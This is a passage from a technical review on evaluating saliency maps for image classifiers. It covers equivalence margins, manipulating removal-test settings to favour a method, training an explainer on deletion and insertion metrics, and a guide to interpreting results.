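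To claim that two methods are equivalent, the researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, called the equivalence margin. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, the methods are equivalent at the usual 5% level. With a margin of 1 point, the larger test shows equivalence and the smaller one shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

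*Playing the Network Backward* calls all non-significant differences "comparable", which is too generous because a method could still be several points worse when the difference isn't significant. On ViT-B/16, a version of its method scored 0.855 in the pointing game and a standard form of LRP scored 0.873, a gap of about 10 images out of 565. If the method succeeded on 15 images where LRP failed and failed on 25 where LRP succeeded, the difference would not be significant, but the 95% interval would run from 4.0 points behind LRP to 0.4 points ahead.

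Equivalence matters most when the new method has another advantage, such as speed. The researcher then needs to show only that the method isn't worse by more than the margin.

### Choosing settings that favour a method

A researcher can also produce a gain by changing the test instead of the maps. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tried this deliberately with LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP. They used a removal test with 18 combinations of settings common in the literature: three sizes for the groups of pixels to remove, three ways of filling them in, and maps with or without standardised scores. They then searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen method.

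The table shows their results on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can rank first, depending on the test settings. On MNIST, switching the fill from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. Standardising a map doesn't change the order of its pixels, so these changes in rank probably come from the fill and the group size.

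ImageNet seemed to leave less room for manipulation. The gradient had the best score with the default settings and with all three manipulated ones. But it had the worst average rank over all the combinations, so other methods must have beaten it under some of them. The test used only 100 images, which makes small differences less certain.

Saliency methods can change rank when the fill changes, even if each method's deletion scores under the two fills are strongly correlated across images. In earlier work on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores with different fills, and recommended choosing one suitable fill instead of testing many. They calculated these correlations across images, for one method at a time, so the results show only that an image with a high score under one fill usually has a high score under another.

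Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination and averaging the ranks. Across their four image collections, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for the gradient, where 0 is best. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is only weak evidence that LRP is better.

Averaging across settings makes it harder to pick a convenient one, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share. Researchers can also choose settings by their outcome without bad intentions, for example by trying black, then grey, then blurring, and stopping when the results look sensible.

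### Training on the metric

*Learn to Rank* trains its explainer network, AHA, directly to produce maps with lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores.

The obstacle is that a small change to one image region's score usually leaves the order of the regions as it was, so the training gets no hint about which way to go. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. For two regions with scores a₁ and a₂, and without the random noise that the training adds, the first region's share of the top rank works out as

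q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ − a₂) / 2τ))

where τ controls the softness. With τ = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 gives the first region a share of 73%, and a lead of 0.3 gives it 95%. Every small change in the scores now has a small effect on the altered images, and training can follow it.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. If researchers judge a map by how its order affects the output, searching for the best order is more direct than relying on a formula to find it. The two metrics don't need annotations, so optimising them doesn't leak hidden answers. Choosing a layer or a temperature by its test score is already a weak form of the same optimisation. AHA also produces a map quickly, in 0.016 seconds on ViT-B/16, although training it took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors.

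However, the training can exploit known flaws in the metrics, such as the outsized effect of removing scattered pixels. AHA is meant to prevent such shortcuts by ranking square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide instead of single pixels, varying the size and position of the squares, and penalising isolated peaks.

Testing whether this worked requires metrics that played no part in the training. The next table compares AHA with three earlier methods on 5,000 images that ViT-B/16 classifies with high confidence. MDA (metric-driven attributions) optimises the same metrics as AHA, but separately for each image. TIS and ViT-CX instead hide parts of the image and record the output. MAS is a variant of deletion and insertion that also accounts for the size of the attribution scores. Each column gives the difference between the two directions of the test, and higher is better.

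| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on the metric AHA was built to optimise and by 0.012 on ROAD. The columns have different scales, but the first lead is about two thirds of the range between the best and worst methods, and the second is about an eighth. MDA beats TIS in the first two columns but loses to it on ROAD. Much of the advantage from optimising therefore seems specific to deletion and insertion, though AHA still came first on ROAD.

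AHA looks better on localisation. On another transformer, AHA and MDA matched object outlines with an average precision of 0.790 and 0.796, compared with 0.705 for TIS. Some of AHA's precision could come from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network inside the explainer that may recognise objects whatever the classifier does. But MDA did about as well, so DINOv3 is probably not the whole reason. The white-circle test on pictures of sunglasses is better evidence of faithfulness, because AHA's map moved to a cue that the classifier had learned to use.

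The evaluation settings also matter. With all 50,000 validation images and three fills, TIS scored 0.496 on insertion minus deletion, ahead of AHA at 0.473 and MDA at 0.456. AHA scored highest, at 0.527, only after three further optimisation steps on each test image. For a method that optimises on each test image, deletion and insertion scores show how well the optimisation worked, so evidence that the maps are better has to come from other tests.

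### Reading the result

The table assumes a paired test, separate images for tuning, and a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the saturated test only | The change suits some detail of that test, or helps with the few images that the old version missed. | Look at the gained and lost images, and see whether the interval on the harder test leaves room for a useful gain. |
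| Gain on the harder test only | The maps are better at what the harder test measures, and the saturated test had no room to show it. | Make sure that the score on the saturated test hasn't dropped, then repeat the harder test on another network. |
| Gain on both tests | This is the strongest evidence of improvement, provided that the tests are of different kinds and the negative control gained nothing. | Try the change on planted evidence, or on the task for which people will use the maps. |
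| Gain shared by the negative control | The change raises scores whether or not the map depends on the model. The maps may be easier to read, but the gain is not evidence of faithfulness. | Process the competing maps in the same way, or use a test on which the control stays at chance level. |
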